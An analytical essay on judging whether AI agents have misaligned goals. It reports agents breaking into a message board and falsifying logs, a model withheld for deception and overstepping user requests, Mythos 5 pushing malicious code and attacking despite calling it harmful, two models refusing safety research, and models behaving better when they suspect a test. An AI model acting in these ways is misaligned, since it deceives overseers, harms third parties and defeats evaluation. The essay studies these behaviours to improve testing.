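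The case supports the second step of the argument, since the same break-in was consistent with two different motives. It also supports the reply about logs, because METR could tell the motives apart only by reading more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Even these records were imperfect, since the agents had falsified entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

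The agents treated the check itself as an obstacle, which is worrying for anyone who relies on checks. They knew the attack was outside their assigned task, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain their behavior. An agent that games a unit test does something similar on a much smaller scale.

The models' general goals are less clear. The agents may have pursued a passing score only because they were in a test that had one. Some also risked failing their own task by joining experiments to learn something useful to the others, which doesn't fit a simple desire for a high personal score. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* discusses an excerpt from the agents' reasoning in which at least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

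The numbers can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary use either, because METR studied agents that had found the message board, not a random sample, and the agents ran on several models, including one that OpenAI uses only internally. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR wants companies to log these incidents and investigate which motives led to the worst ones and how training produced those motives.

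### A useful model that OpenAI withheld

GPT-6.1 Astra is a test case for the fourth step of the argument. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October, and that the model could carry out more complex tasks with less human help. Usefulness of this kind makes deployment likely.

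OpenAI cancelled the release in September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting truthfully what it had done.

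So developers don't always deploy useful models, and a developer that tests conduct separately from performance can act when the two differ. The case also shows that newer models don't automatically behave better. OpenAI found the problem by testing conduct, and a record of completed tasks might well have hidden it, particularly if the model misreported its own actions.

The results don't establish that the model had a misaligned goal. An agent can exceed its authority because it is pursuing something its users don't want, or because it misjudges what they would approve. It can also misreport its work for various reasons. One cancelled release doesn't show how often models with similar problems pass. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make it, since another company under more commercial pressure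 might choose differently.

A developer can train a model until it passes the tests that its predecessor failed. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that removing easily detected misbehaviour may be the easy part of alignment, and that success there is little evidence about the rest. If AI agents do more of the testing, their errors matter too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that agents with no intention of sabotage could still produce convincing but wrong safety assessments, because much alignment research has no clear standard to check it against. A company could then deploy a misaligned model without meaning to.

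### A model that suspects a test

Tests aimed at conduct have their own weakness, which is that the model may recognise them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model was right, and noticing this is not misconduct, but good behaviour in such a test may not carry over to situations in which the model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

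Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves in 5% of other cases. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate of misbehavior is 0.2%. If it suspects one in only 10% of its ordinary work, the true rate there is 4.5%, more than 20 times as high. But if suspicion doesn't change its behavior, the test is accurate however often the model suspects one. The 96% figure doesn't show which is true, because it measures how often the model considered being in a test, not what it did as a result.

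After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic both tested various models in simulated versions of it, and the newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Both explanations could be partly true. In AISI's account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) say that awareness may explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, which never continued the attack in their experiments on the original incident.

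Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated when it acted against them.

### Observations that would test goals

The simplest improvement is to examine the agent's proposals before any check filters them. The shop could connect its agent to a fake payment service, send it realistic requests and record everything it tries to do. As with random tests of code, about 300 independent requests will probably reveal a tendency to overpay 1% of the time, while finding one that appears once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 requests. These tests risk no money, so the shop can run many more of them than it could with real customers.

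Varying the checks while keeping the request the same is better still. In some runs the shop could tell the agent that a filter will examine every refund, in others that nobody will look, and in others say nothing about checks. If Model B overpays ten times in 1,000 when it expects no filter and never when it expects one, the expectation of being checked explains its good conduct, and the shop should not give it an unchecked job. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because the model might suspect a test in every version.

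UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* similarly describes alignment evaluations as having to test whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, not only whether it can. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four models the chance to sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no sabotage, though two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to do the research. This is evidence about the models' conduct, but it covers only one kind of harm and models from 2025.

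Järviniemi and colleagues' study of Mythos 5 shows how much testing a model under varied conditions can reveal. During the July incident, the model had tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The researchers took the agent's summary of its work from just before that step, added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked it directly about the maintainer.

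When about four pieces of evidence were added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 pieces. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the question was worded.

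Watching what a model does is therefore more reliable than asking it about its own conduct. The experiment is also better evidence about the model's goals than a count of harmful acts would be, because it rules out an innocent explanation, that the model lacked the relevant facts. But it doesn't show that Mythos 5 wanted to harm anyone. A strong tendency to finish the task, with too little concern for other people, would produce the same results. The explicit instruction stopped most of the attacks, which is hard to explain if the model had a fixed aim of carrying them out.

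Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that translate parts of this activity into readable form, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readouts linked this awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

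That is more informative than the 96%, because it concerns choices as well as thoughts. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The missing experiment is to weaken the internal signal for "this is a test", rerun the same scenarios and count how often the model's behaviour changes. If it behaved just as well, its good results would become much better evidence about its goals. If it behaved worse, the developer would have found a problem that clean, filtered outputs could not reveal, however many there were.
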